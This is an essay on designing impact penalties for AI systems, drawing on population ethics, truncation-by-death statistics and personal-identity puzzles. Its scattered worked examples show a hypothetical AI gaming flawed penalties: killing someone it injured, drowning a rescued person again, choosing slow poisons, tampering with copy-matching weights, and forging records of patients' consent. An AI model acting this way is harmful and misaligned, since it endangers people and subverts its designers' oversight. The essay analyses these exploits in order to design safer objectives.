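Suppose that in the year after the bus AI reroutes a line, 100 children are born in the town in each world. None of them are the same people, but every child in either world has options of 0.7, so the new route has changed nobody's prospects. (The figures here and below are illustrative, and each person has a weight of 1.) If the designer matches only people who are strictly identical, and the program enters 0 for anyone missing from a world, the penalty with absolute differences is

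100 · |0.7 − 0| + 100 · |0 − 0.7| = 140

With truncated differences it is

100 · max(0.7 − 0, 0) + 100 · max(0 − 0.7, 0) = 70

If the program instead pairs each newborn with one in the other world, the penalty is 100 · max(0.7 − 0.7, 0) = 0. For comparison, Ana's lost connection to work adds 0.3 at the same weight.

The false penalty's size is a smaller problem than its failure to penalize harm to the children who are actually born. The truncated version counts only the absence of the children who would otherwise have been born, so it stays at 70 even if the AI lowers every newborn's options to 0.4 or prevents all the births. Absolute differences are worse still, because lowering the newborns' options to 0.4 reduces the penalty from 140 to 110, and preventing the births reduces it to 70.

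An AI under the truncated penalty can avoid the penalty by doing nothing, since its actual world is then the same as the inaction baseline. If its task is valuable enough to outweigh the penalty, it can act, and then it has no further reason to be careful with the newborns. Doing nothing may not be enough under Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on, because people waiting for an idle AI to act spend their days slightly differently than they would in that baseline.

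### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen found much the same problem in ethics. Their target is non-consequentialism, the family of moral views on which good results don't always justify an act. The argument has five premises:

1. Ordinary acts change who is born, and through those people they cause a great many harms and benefits that nobody can foresee.
2. Nobody has more reason to expect these harms from acting than from staying still, and the same goes for the benefits.
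3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, while reasons to provide a benefit are not correspondingly stronger than reasons to allow one.
4. Reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons to provide an equally large benefit.
5. The unforeseeable effects matter far more in total than the foreseeable ones.

It follows that people should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd, and so would reject the third and fourth premises together unless there is another way to avoid the conclusion. They compare everyday life to a box containing two enchanted dice. Anyone who shakes the box gets a dollar, but a low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone. Most non-consequentialists would not shake the box, but the argument implies that they take the same kind of gamble whenever they drive to buy milk.

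An impact penalty contains both asymmetries in an extreme form. The baseline assigns inaction zero penalty by definition, whereas MacAskill and Mogensen aren't fully confident that keeping still always counts as merely allowing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone, for example, you can suffocate them by not moving. Truncation gives benefits no weight. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a forum post, objects that the paralysis argument works only if harms outweigh benefits very heavily, and that anyone who weighed them that way would have to oppose having children. A moral theory can avoid this objection by letting many benefits outweigh a few harms, but a truncated penalty can't.

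In the paralysis argument, though, the harm falls largely on people who would have existed anyway, such as someone hit by a driver who owes their existence to your shopping trip. The penalty in the 100-births calculation comes instead from the absence of the baseline's children. MacAskill and Mogensen use this point in answering the objection that an act can harm only people who would also have existed without it, and that such people soon become scarce. They expect hundreds or thousands of years to pass before everyone an act affects also owes their existence to it.

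So a designer can account for the newborns and still get too high a penalty. Suppose that drivers born after the branch point injure ten older residents in each world, but not the same ten, and that an injury lowers a person's options from 0.7 to 0.2. Comparing the worlds run by run gives a truncated penalty of 10 · 0.5 = 5, even if every resident faced the same risk in both. Coupling the random numbers doesn't fix this, because the accidents have real causes that differ between the worlds. Comparing each resident's expected options gives a penalty of 0 when the risks are the same.

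*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) defends a moral version of this repair, on which the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it if the act raises nobody's risk of harm in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen reject a related reply with the case of a self-driving ambulance that runs over a pedestrian whenever this saves more people on board. Everyone in town might be safer with such an ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen still think the town may not use it. The ambulance differs from the reshuffled accidents because it kills by a mechanism that its buyers know about. A designer can respect both judgments by comparing outcomes run by run where the model can trace how the AI's act hurts someone, and using expected values for the distant effects of changed births.

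Two other ways out are unsuitable for a penalty. *The Paralysis of Deontology* (2021), a blog post, suggests restricting the constraint to harms that people intend or use as a means. Side effects are by definition neither intended nor used as a means, so a penalty with that exemption would miss most of what it is meant to prevent. MacAskill and Mogensen favor devoting one's life to improving the very long-run future, so that the hoped-for benefits are as large as the unforeseeable harms, but an AI that could justify acting only by reshaping the future would hardly be low-impact.

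### Four ways to handle the newborns

The next table compares strict identity with four remedies. In the first two cases, the baseline has 100 newborns, each with options of 0.7. In the third, 50 children in the north of the town have options of 0.9 and 50 in the south have 0.5, and the AI's act swaps these values. All figures use truncated losses, and the anonymous measure is the fall in the newborns' total options.

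| Rule for newborns | Act changes only who is born | Act also lowers newborns' options to 0.4 | Act swaps north and south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict identity, absent people at 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Leave them out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair by parent and birth order | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Pair as many as possible, with the least total loss | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Count them anonymously | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Leaving later people out is the easiest remedy, and it removes the false penalty completely, but it also removes any protection for those people. Parfit imagines someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later, and argues that it makes no moral difference that the child didn't exist when the glass was left. Under this remedy, an AI that left the glass would get no penalty for the injury. With the inaction baseline, an AI that has run for thirty years can ignore the losses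 of almost everyone under thirty. The stepwise baseline adds children as they are conceived, but by then the glass is lying in both worlds, so the injury never counts. Some indirect protection remains, because people alive at the branch point may have the goal of having healthy children.

Pairing by parent and birth order treats Ana's first child in one world as the counterpart of Ana's first child in the other. Simulations already line up births in a similar way when they assign random numbers. Klein and colleagues, for example, derive slots from a parent. A matching rule goes further because it treats the two children as one person when calculating losses.

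Parfit discusses the reasoning behind such a rule in the case of a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. If she waited several years, she could give a child a better start in life, so we want to tell her that having a child now will be worse for her child. But if she waited, she would have a different child, and the one she has now, whose life is worth living, would never exist. The phrase "her child" in our objection therefore doesn't refer to any particular child. Parfit compares bringing about a better outcome for "her child" in this way to a general who always makes his side win by switching sides whenever he is about to lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, several philosophers have since argued that an act can be worse for whoever fits a description, such as "the child produced by the couple."

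A designer can pair newborns without winning that argument. Parfit gives a reason to count the fall from 0.7 to 0.4 that doesn't depend on identity: if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Pairing newborns also applies his point that when we can't predict how an act will affect who exists, we can usually ignore that effect and reason as if the same people would exist whatever we did.

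A proposal described in the Encyclopedia also supports pairing by parent. It starts from the tiny chance, judged just before the parents choose, that any particular child will exist under either option. In the town, the chances of all the possible children add up to 100 births. If each possible child has the same chance of being born in both worlds, and prospects fall from 0.7 to 0.4, the expected losses add up to 100 · 0.3 = 30. Pairing by parent gives the same figure without a list of everyone who might have been born. The reasoning doesn't extend to the 14-year-old, because the child she would have now has practically no chance of existing if she waits for years.

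The drawback is that some pairs are arbitrary. If Ana has a child with Ben in one world and with Chi in the other, the program has to trace the child through either Ana or the other parent. If Ana's first child is never born in the actual world, the program compares her second child with the elder sibling from the counterfactual world. These mismatches accumulate over the generations, as more of the parents exist in only one world.

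Meacham's *saturation* condition requires that as many people as possible have counterparts, however unlike they are, so it doesn't need the family tree. He includes it because moral judgments tend to be comparative, and we want to compare two populations person by person even when we know they contain different people. In the 14-year-old's case, the mother corresponds to herself, which leaves the two possible children to correspond to each other. If a child born now would have a well-being of 5 and one born later would have 10, having the child now does 5 units of harm, which is the verdict most people want.

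The Encyclopedia questions whether proposals of this kind still explain the wrong by what is bad for a particular person. Two strangers with different parents can be counterparts under Meacham's rule, and it is hard to see why one's good fortune should give the other a complaint. For an impact penalty, the more practical problem is that the rule's least-harm condition hides the swap between north and south that pairing by parent detects.

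Anonymous counting also misses the swap, and it needs a rule for comparing populations of different sizes. A measure of total options treats 175 newborns at 0.4 as no worse than 100 at 0.7, since both add up to 70. This is a small version of Parfit's *repugnant conclusion*, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, flourishing one. Taking the average avoids this, but it would count preventing every birth in the south as an improvement, because the average would rise from the baseline of 0.7 to 0.9.

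For the first generation, pairing by parent is the best of the four, because it detects both worse prospects and transfers between families. For later generations, where family trees no longer match, an anonymous count by district or income group is less misleading than a long list of arbitrary pairs. The designer should report both results separately from the losses of people alive at the branch point, since those losses fall on particular people.

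A matching rule cannot settle what the penalty should be when the two worlds contain different numbers of people. Suppose an AI makes contraception easier to get, and births fall from 100 to 80. Entering 0 for the missing children adds 20 · 0.7 = 14 to the penalty, although their would-be parents have gained options. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom the Encyclopedia quotes, held that morality favors "making people happy" but is neutral about "making happy people." A designer who agrees will add no penalty for the missing 20, and will rely on the parents' loss of options to penalize an AI that prevents births against their will. Someone who thinks that good lives add value to the world will want a penalty for the missing children. This is an ethical disagreement, and the people who will live with the AI have as much standing in it as the programmer. Whatever they decide, the program has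 to record why a person has no counterpart, because otherwise a penalty of 0 that is defensible for a child nobody conceived could also be applied to people the AI kills.

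## Decide what a person who is dead in one world counts for

If the AI's plan kills Ana, we can still trace her from the branch point into both worlds: she lives in the baseline and dies in the actual world. Her options score 0.8 in the baseline but have no score in the actual world, so the designer has to decide what score to assign. Several reasonable-looking choices penalize killing Ana less than injuring her.

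Medical statisticians have the same gap in their data when a patient dies before an outcome is measured. They call the problem *truncation by death* and have tried most of the ways of filling the gap.

### An outcome that doesn't exist

von Felten, Vanetta and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes truncated by death in RCTs*, describe a trial of the hormone erythropoietin in very preterm babies who have had bleeding in the brain. The main outcome is the child's IQ at the age of five, but 19 of the 121 babies died before they were two. If a family moves away, the child still has an IQ, and the researchers just don't know it. A child who died has no IQ to know. Statisticians call the first situation censoring and the second truncation, a distinction that Deng, Chang and Zhou (2021), in *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding*, also stress.

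The obvious remedy, comparing the survivors in one arm of the trial with the survivors in the other, can be badly misleading, as Rubin (2006) shows with an invented population in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*. Rubin sorts people into four groups by whether they would live with the treatment and whether they would live without it. The group names below follow Zehavi and Nevo (2021), *A matching framework for truncation by death problems*. On Rubin's scale for quality of life, 900 is good, 700 is fair and 600 is poor.

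| Group | Share | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Protected | 40% | 600 | dead |
| Harmed | 20% | dead | 800 |
| Never-survivors | 20% | dead | dead |

Researchers running a trial never see this table, because each patient gets only one treatment. They see treated survivors, a mixture of always-survivors and protected people who average 700, and untreated survivors, a mixture of always-survivors and harmed people who average 750. Because these groups contain different people, the treatment seems to lower quality of life by 50 points, although it adds 200 points for always-survivors, the only people who have a figure in both columns. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026) show in *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* that a gap between treated and untreated survivors can appear even when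 the treatment has no effect on the quality of life of always-survivors.

Rubin's solution is to look at the always-survivors alone. The *survivor average causal effect* is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | alive under both]

where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment, Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it, and E is the average over everyone who would live either way. In the table it is 900 − 700 = 200.

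### The objections, and what statisticians use instead

Stensrud, Robins and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional separable effects*, object that nobody can observe who the always-survivors are. The group may be small and unusual, or may not exist, and estimating the effect generally requires assumptions that no experiment could refute. Zehavi and Nevo name the most common one, *monotonicity*, the assumption that the treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. That is plausible for many drugs, but in an impact penalty it would rule out in advance the deaths that the penalty is supposed to detect.

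Part of this criticism doesn't apply to a designer who simulates both worlds. If the two rollouts share their random numbers, the program can check whether Ana survives in each and put her in the right group. Without shared random numbers, chance would partly determine which group each person is put in.

One alternative to the survivor effect is a *composite outcome*, which gives the dead a value, often zero, and averages over everyone. Rubin objects that this mixes facts with value judgments. Suppose the four groups were equally large, so that the treatment didn't change the overall survival rate. With 0 for the dead, the average effect would be (200 + 600 − 800 + 0)/4 = 0, and the treatment would look useless even though it helps the always-survivors. People also differ in how they trade life against quality of life. Rubin suggests that a weak 90-year-old may prefer a score of 600 to death,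 while an Olympic athlete may not. Baklicharov, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt (2025) point out in *Robust evaluation of treatment effects in longitudinal studies with truncation by death* that a composite also obscures whether a treatment changed the outcome, survival or both.

Stensrud and colleagues instead split the treatment into two parts, one that acts on survival and one that acts on quality of life. For example, a chemotherapy drug might kill cancer cells and also cause nausea by binding to certain receptors in the brain. A chemist could alter it to kill the cancer cells without binding to the receptors. If nausea doesn't affect survival, the same patients survive on either version, and comparing their quality of life on the two versions isolates the effect of the nausea. This effect is called a *conditional separable effect*. A future trial could test whether the nausea part affects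 survival by giving the two parts in all four combinations.

Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, compare each patient's outcomes under two treatments for as long as the patient would be alive under both. If one treatment would keep the patient alive longer, they describe the extra time separately. They tried this and several older methods on a trial of two chemotherapies in 487 men with advanced prostate cancer, with quality of life scored from 0 to 100.

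| What the method compares | Estimated benefit of the newer chemotherapy |
|---|---|
| Always-survivors at one year | 5.99 |
| Each patient at the last visit they would reach under both treatments | 4.28 |
| Conditional separable effect at one year | 1.19 |
| Each patient at their own last visit alive | 0.91 |

The same data give four estimates of the difference, ranging from about 1 point to 6, depending on how the analyst treats the deaths. A difference of about 5 points is usually taken to matter to patients. All four estimates are compatible with no effect, so the trial doesn't settle which drug is better for quality of life.

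### Six ways to fill in Ana's blank

Each of these methods can be turned into a rule for an impact penalty. In the next table, Ana's options are 0.8 in the baseline. In one column, the AI kills her suddenly, and in the other, it injures her and her options fall at once to 0.3. The losses are truncated, and Ana's weight is 1.

| What goes in the blank | Method it comes from | Loss if Ana dies | Loss if Ana is injured |
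|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, Ana is left out | Survivor average causal effect | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ana's last score before death | Last observation carried forward | 0 | 0.5 |
| The score Ana would have had if still alive | Hypothetical outcome | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ana's average score while alive | While-alive average | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Composite outcome | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| A fixed charge of 1 | Survivor effect, with deaths counted separately | 1 | 0.5 |

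Four of the six rules assign a loss of 0 to killing Ana. A more careful method from Baklicharov and colleagues does too. It compares a treated and an untreated patient at the last visit when both were alive, so that a longer life in one arm can't distort the comparison. Ana was perfectly well at the last moment when both versions of her were alive, so her death adds no loss.

No designer would choose this result, but one could easily produce it by accident. Some widely used data software skips blanks by default when averaging, and a programmer may drop incomplete rows to avoid an error message. Von Felten and colleagues note that researchers often analyse only the complete cases, even though statisticians know that this biases the result.

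### Why the survivor effect is fine in a trial and disastrous as an objective

In *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death*, Ortholand, Lee and Bind (2026) simulated a treatment that improves patients' physical function but shortens their lives. On its own, the survivor average causal effect showed only the benefit. They still recommend it, as long as researchers also report the *restricted mean survival time*, the average time patients live up to a fixed date. A doctor who reads both can see that the treatment helps survivors but that fewer patients survive.

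von Felten and colleagues also defend the survivor effect for their trial of preterm babies. Some of these babies will die whatever the researchers do, most were likely to live, and nobody expected the hormone to change how many did. The always-survivors should therefore make up most of the babies in the trial.

None of this carries over to an AI that chooses its actions partly to keep the penalty low. If the designer leaves out the dead, the penalty adds up losses only over the people who are alive in both the baseline and the world that follows the AI's action. The action therefore affects both the size of the losses and whose losses count. Unlike a drug in a trial, the AI can choose to kill particular people to improve its results. If it has injured Ana, killing her cuts its penalty from 0.5 to 0, which is worth 1 point of reward when β = 2. The incentive is greatest for the people the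 AI has hurt most, because they add most to the sum. Reporting deaths to the operators in a separate column wouldn't help, since the column isn't part of the reward.

Used as an objective, separable effects have the same drawback, because they hold fixed whatever part of the action affects survival. They could still help with diagnosis. If a new bus route removes a stop and sends more traffic past a school, the designer could simulate each change without the other to learn which one reduces people's options and which one causes deaths.

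This leaves zero and the fixed charge.

### Does a dead person have zero, or nothing?

Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death is not present, and once it is present we no longer exist. Leaving Ana out of the sum follows the same reasoning, since after her death there is no Ana to have lost anything. The usual reply is the *deprivation account*, which Thomas Nagel defended in a 1970 essay. On this view, death is bad for Ana because it deprives her of the good things she would have had if she had lived. We measure how bad it is by comparing the life she had with the one she would otherwise have had. An impact penalty with a baseline is already set up to make that comparison.

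Philosophers who accept the deprivation account disagree about what welfare level, if any, a dead person has. Ben Bradley, in *Well-Being and Death* (2009), holds that the dead have a welfare level of zero. On this view, death is bad for Ana at each later time when she would have been doing well. Critics answer that a dead person has no welfare level, just as a shoe has none, and that nobody can be worse off at a time when they have no level.

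A designer mostly doesn't have to settle this dispute. Suppose Ana would have lived another ten years with options of 0.8 in each. Those years add up to 8 in the baseline and 0 in the actual world, whether the program enters a zero for each year or has no years to add. Comparing lifetime totals therefore gives the same loss as the zero rule, without assuming that the dead have a level of anything. The designer does need to add up the years instead of averaging over those when Ana was alive, because her average up to her death would be the same in both worlds.

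Zero is also easier to defend for options than for welfare. Rubin remarks that a study of job training might measure wages, "not income", since people without a job have no wage. They do have an income from work, which is zero. Options are more like income here, because Ana's options are how well she could attain a range of goals from a given state, and if she is dead she can't attain any. One of her goals may still come true, such as her child finishing school, but she can no longer do anything about it.

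Another advantage of the options scale is that it stops at 0, so being dead never scores higher than being alive. Welfare can be negative, so if a penalty used welfare and gave the dead a level of 0, killing someone in great pain would count as making them better off.

The zero rule fails for people who have few options. Someone who is very ill or in prison may have options of 0.1, so killing them adds 0.1 to the penalty, less than the 0.3 for taking away Ana's bus to work. The deprivation account similarly implies that a death is less bad for the person who dies if they had less to lose. Many philosophers accept this, but it doesn't follow that killing that person is less wrong. Under what Jeff McMahan calls the equal wrongness thesis, killing one person is normally as wrong as killing another, however much each had left to lose. A penalty meant to stop an AI from killing people should follow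 this thesis, so it needs a term for killing that doesn't depend on the victim's options.

### Setting the charge

Write L, as before, for the charge when a person has no counterpart. For someone alive at the branch point, the loss is then

- max(V_b − V_a, 0) if they are alive in both worlds,
- L if they are alive only in the baseline,
- 0 if they are dead in the baseline,

where V_b and V_a are their options in the baseline and in the actual world.

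L has to be at least 1, the most a living person can lose, so that the AI never gains by turning an injury into a death. Suppose L were 0.5, and the AI had already lowered Ana's options from 0.8 to 0.1. The loss would be 0.7, and killing her would reduce it to 0.5.

The loss L for a person who is dead in one world can't be infinite, even if a designer wants to rule killing out. Ortholand and colleagues studied a composite outcome that counts a death caused by the treatment as −∞ and a death prevented as +∞, so that no change in function can outweigh either. Such values can't be averaged, so they took the median, but in their simulations it also became infinite once enough patients had died. In a penalty that averages over many runs, an infinite L would make every action with any chance of killing someone infinitely bad. Any new bus route slightly changes the risk of a fatal accident, so the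 AI would have no reason to prefer a safe route to a dangerous one.

If L is finite, a large enough task reward can outweigh a death. With β = 2 and L = 1, a plan that is certain to kill one person scores better overall if it adds more than 2 to the task reward, so the designer should check that no task offers a reward close to that. This is one reason to make L much larger than 1. With L = 1,000, a one-in-a-million risk of death would still add only 0.001 to the penalty before multiplying by β, so the AI could run its buses.

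The measure also needs a rule for the timing of deaths, because everyone dies eventually. The AI's buses affect traffic, which affects how quickly ambulances arrive, so many people who die in both worlds will die at slightly different times. If L applies to anyone who dies even a second earlier in the actual world, it may apply to roughly half of these people. Charging in proportion to the time lost, much as restricted mean survival time does, avoids this. But if the penalty also discounts the future by 5% a year, the charge is about 0.87 · L for someone with forty years to live and about 0.05 · L for someone with one year to live, which brings back the unequal protection that the charge was meant to remove.

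A compromise is to let the charge rise from 0 to L over a short margin, say a month, and then stay at L. A death one day early is then charged about a thirtieth of L, and a death one year early is charged L, the same as one forty years early. A patient with a week to live would have only about a quarter of the normal protection, so the margin should be no longer than the model's timing errors require.

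Ortholand and colleagues object more generally to treating death as the worst outcome, because people with a fatal disease may reasonably prefer a shorter life with less disability. The penalty ignores this preference and would apply to a medical AI that switched off a ventilator at the patient's request. The designer could exempt deaths that people choose, but the AI would then have an incentive to persuade people to choose death or to forge the record of their choice. It is safer to leave such decisions to human doctors and keep the penalty for every death the AI causes.

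### When the AI saves someone

In the reverse case, Ben would have drowned, but the AI pulls him out of the river, and his options are 0.7. He belongs to Rubin's protected group. If the dead count as 0, the truncated difference is max(0 − 0.7, 0) = 0, and the absolute difference is |0 − 0.7| = 0.7. Under an absolute penalty, saving a life therefore counts as a large side effect.

Under the full inaction baseline, Ben stays dead for as long as the AI runs, so each step that he is actually alive adds another 0.7 to the penalty before it is multiplied by β. Suppose the AI earns a single reward of 10 for the rescue, β = 2, 20 steps remain, and nothing is discounted. If Ben lives, the penalties add up to 20 · 2 · 0.7 = 28, and the AI ends with −18. If it pushes Ben back into the river after one step, it ends with 10 − 1.4 = 8.6. Krakovna and colleagues found the same offsetting in their example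 of a vase on a conveyor belt.

The next table shows what the AI would be charged, before multiplying by β, under each combination of baseline and difference.

| Penalty | Step of the rescue | Each later step with Ben alive | Step at which the AI kills Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, full inaction baseline | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Truncated, full inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute, stepwise baseline | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
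| Truncated, stepwise baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

In the second row, truncation removes the reason to kill Ben, but it also removes any reason not to. Because Ben is dead in the baseline, nothing the AI does to him afterwards can count as a loss. Krakovna and colleagues mention a milder version of this problem with the stepwise baseline. If a car on a winding road would crash when its AI does nothing, the AI gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Truncation would likewise give no protection to people who owe their lives to the AI, and for a medical AI that has run for ten years, that could be thousands of patients.

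The stepwise baseline fixes this. One step after the rescue, Ben is also alive in the baseline, with options of 0.7, and from then on he has the same protection as anyone else. With the fixed charge, the penalty for killing Ben would be L instead of 0.7.

Even the last row only removes the penalty for rescuing Ben. If saving him isn't part of the task and takes extra effort, the AI will let him drown, because an impact penalty doesn't reward good deeds. This matters most when the AI itself put the person in danger, as in the red-light example, where the stepwise baseline doesn't reward the AI for braking.

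A designer could calculate truncated losses against both baselines and use the larger as the penalty. The full inaction baseline would then give the AI a reason to brake, while the stepwise baseline would protect Ben after the rescue. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, and running both baselines takes more computing time.

### Deaths that come later

Both the fixed charge and the zero rule depend on the program noticing the death. Take the gas tap again, and suppose that Chi, whose options are 0.5, will die three steps after the AI opens it. The stepwise baseline alone never registers this death, but an inaction rollout catches it when the AI opens the tap. Using the discounted average of Krakovna and colleagues and 0 for the dead, Chi's rollout value is 0.5 with the tap closed. With it open, only the first three steps contribute:

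(1 − γ) · [0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ²] = 0.5 · (1 − γ³)

The loss is the difference, 0.5γ³, which is 0.36 when γ = 0.9. A death k steps after the action gives a loss of γᵏ times the person's options. If a slow poison takes fifty steps to kill Chi, the loss is 0.003 with γ = 0.9 and 0.30 with γ = 0.99. An AI with a low γ therefore has a reason to prefer slow methods. The designer should choose γ based on how long the AI's actions could take to kill someone, not on how far ahead the task requires it to plan.

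The fixed charge needn't shrink in this way. The program can add L in full whenever a person dies in the actual rollout but lives longer in the baseline rollout by more than the margin. It has to add L outside the average that Krakovna and colleagues take over each rollout before comparing the two, because anything inside that average is discounted. The rollouts still have to run long enough to include the death.

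## Decide how to compare one person with several copies

A death leaves a matching rule with nobody to pick, and a split leaves it with too many candidates. Suppose surgeons acting on the AI's plan divide Ana's brain and put each half into a new body, and two people wake up with Ana's memories and character. In the baseline nobody operates, and Ana's options are 0.8. In the actual world one successor has options of 0.7. The other, who came away with neither the job nor the flat, has 0.2. (These figures are illustrative, each person has a weight of 1 unless stated otherwise, and "copy" below means anyone who continues a person after a split or a duplication.)

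A one-to-one rule has to choose between the copies. Tracing Ana forward from the branch point doesn't settle the choice, because each copy is continuous with her. If the program picks the first, the loss is 0.1, and if it picks the second, the loss is 0.6. Either way, it treats the other copy as someone unrelated to Ana. Counting both copies as Ana doesn't work either. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the proof that two distinct people can't both be identical to the person they came from, because identity is transitive.

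If one copy keeps Ana's old body, tracking bodies identifies that copy as Ana, but the AI then incurs no penalty for anything it does to the other copy.

### What becomes of someone who splits

Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, takes this operation from the philosopher David Wiggins and considers three possible outcomes. Ana might not survive, she might survive as one of the two resulting people, or she might survive as both. The first is hard to accept because people have survived with half their brains destroyed. Ana would presumably survive if only one half reached a new body and the other half perished, and it is hard to see how a second successful transplant could kill her. The second fails because the halves are exactly alike, so nothing could make her one person rather than the other. The third makes no sense if surviving means being identical with a later person. One could say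 that the two copies together make up a third person, who is Ana, but Parfit points out that it then becomes awkward to count people. If the copies fight a duel and one dies, it's unclear whether that was a murder, a suicide or both, and how many people are left.

Parfit avoids this problem by separating survival from identity. In his view, neither copy is Ana, but her relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. When that relation branches, he would give each branch the importance we usually give to identity. This suggests a matching rule that gives Ana two full counterparts, although Parfit was writing about survival and proposed no such rule.

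The lecture notes *Survival and Identity*, which share their title with David Lewis's 1976 chapter, explain how Lewis kept the common-sense view that identity is what matters. Lewis takes a person to be a series of brief *stages*, each linked to all the others by memory, character and the like. The series must also be *maximal*, meaning it isn't part of a longer series of the same kind. Ana's stages before the operation belong to two such series, one for each copy. So there were two people all along, who shared every stage until the operation. We say there was one person before the operation because we usually count people by the stages they have at the time.

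On this theory, Ana needs two rows in the actual world. The baseline has only one Ana because there is no operation, but Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, suggest that an unsplit person is plausibly the counterpart of each person the split would have produced. Lewis's counterpart relation allows this because it need not be one-to-one. None of these philosophers discusses penalties, but applying the idea to one means comparing each copy with the full 0.8. A designer can draw the same rule from Parfit, although he and Lewis disagree about what a person is.

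Robert Nozick argues in *Personal Identity through Time* (1981) that the same person at a later time is the earlier person's *closest continuer*. The later Ana is whoever continues the earlier Ana more closely than anyone else does, so if two people tie, neither is Ana. Used as a matching rule, this theory gives Ana at most one counterpart, and none after a perfectly even split.

An AI could easily manipulate a penalty built on that rule. If the copies tie and the missing Ana is scored as 0, the loss is 0.8. If the better-off copy is slightly closer to the old Ana, the loss is 0.1, and if the worse-off copy is closer, it is 0.6. Nozick says the theory doesn't by itself determine which dimensions of closeness count or how much, so the designer has to set the weights. An AI with access to those weights could choose its loss by altering a few of one copy's memories. It could also break the tie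 by killing the copy at 0.2. If the program then matched the survivor to Ana and added nothing for the dead copy, the loss would drop from 0.8 to 0.1.

Philosophers often complain that such theories violate the "only *a* and *b*" rule, under which only facts about *a* and *b* should settle whether they are the same. Hawley, in *Fission, Fusion and Intrinsic Facts*, replies that this complaint identifies a feature of the theories without explaining why it is a problem. Whether or not it is a problem in metaphysics, it is fairly clearly one for an impact penalty, because if Ana's match depends on a third person, the AI can change the match by doing something to that person.

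### Six ways to calculate Ana's loss

The table applies six rules to the worked case and two others. In the middle column, the AI makes a hundred copies, each with options of 0.7. In the last column, it injures Ana, reducing her options from 0.8 to 0.2, and then makes a healthy copy with options of 0.8 from a scan taken before the injury. Without the copy, the injury would count as a loss of 0.6.

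| Rule | Copies at 0.7 and 0.2 | A hundred copies at 0.7 | Ana injured, plus a healthy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No counterpart, enter 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Use the best-off copy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Use the average | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Use the sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the worst-off copy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Compare each copy with 0.8 and add the losses | 0.7 | 10 | 0.6 |

Giving Ana no counterpart treats copying as killing. (With the fixed charge L for a death, the first row would be L instead of 0.8.) An AI under this rule will almost never copy anyone, which some designers will be happy with. But under the full inaction baseline, once Ana has split, the loss stays the same whatever happens to the copies, so the AI can take every option away from both of them without adding to its penalty.

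Using the best-off copy rewards the AI for looking after one copy and neglecting the rest. It also lets the AI hide an injury, since one healthy copy brings the loss to 0 even though the injured Ana still exists.

The sum is worse still, as an example from Briggs and Nolan shows. A hospital owns a machine that splits people and leaves them in chronic pain. Each pass through the machine leaves every resulting person a little more than half as well off as the person who went in. Total welfare rises with each pass, so an ethics committee that maximises the total has to approve one pass after another, until the pain nearly outweighs everything good in the patients' lives. Similarly, if Ana's options are worth 0.8, the AI could split her into two people at 0.41, then four at 0.21, then eight at 0.11. The sums are 0.82, 0.84 and 0.88, all above 0.8, so the loss is 0 throughout. Yet every one of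 these people would plausibly have been better off if nobody had split, as Briggs and Nolan say of their patients.

Parfit compares division to a drug that doubles your years of life, except that the extra years run at the same time. This may be a good reason to add up the copies' welfare, but not their options, because eight people who can each attain very little are no substitute for one person who can attain a lot.

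With the average, one copy's gain can offset the other's loss. If the copies had options of 1 and 0.2, the average would be 0.6 and the loss 0.2. A designer can partly fix this by comparing each copy with 0.8 before averaging the losses, which gives (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3. This doesn't change the last column of the table, where making a healthy copy still halves the penalty for injuring Ana.

Using the worst-off copy prevents the AI from hiding the injury, but it protects only that copy. Once one copy is at 0.2, the AI can lower the other from 0.7 to 0.2 without increasing the penalty.

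Only the last rule counts every loss to every copy, and under it an extra copy can never lower the penalty. But it nearly forbids copying. Ana had one job, one flat and one bank account, so most of her copies will have fewer options than she would have had, and a hundred small losses add up to 10. For an AI that might make copies on its own initiative, that drawback seems acceptable to me, and the rule is a sensible default.

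It also avoids a problem that *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* (Thornley, 2024) raises for moral theories that give less weight to the welfare of "extra" people, such as those who would exist only if we acted in a certain way. If the people who result from a split are extra, these theories can rule out a split that is good for everyone involved. If they aren't extra, and the theory adds up welfare, it can require us to create a happy copy of one person instead of relieving another person's suffering. A truncated penalty on lost options never rewards the AI for making a copy, however happy the copy would be.

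### Counting someone who is about to split

If there were two Anas all along, a harm to Ana before the operation might have to count twice. Briggs and Nolan illustrate the consequences with six people about to share a cherry pie. The first slice gives anyone 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice adds half as much as the one before, so eating all six slices gives one person 63 units. The group then learns that doctors will divide one of them into a hundred people next week. If Lewis's theory is right, and we count people rather than stages, all hundred people are already at the table before the division.

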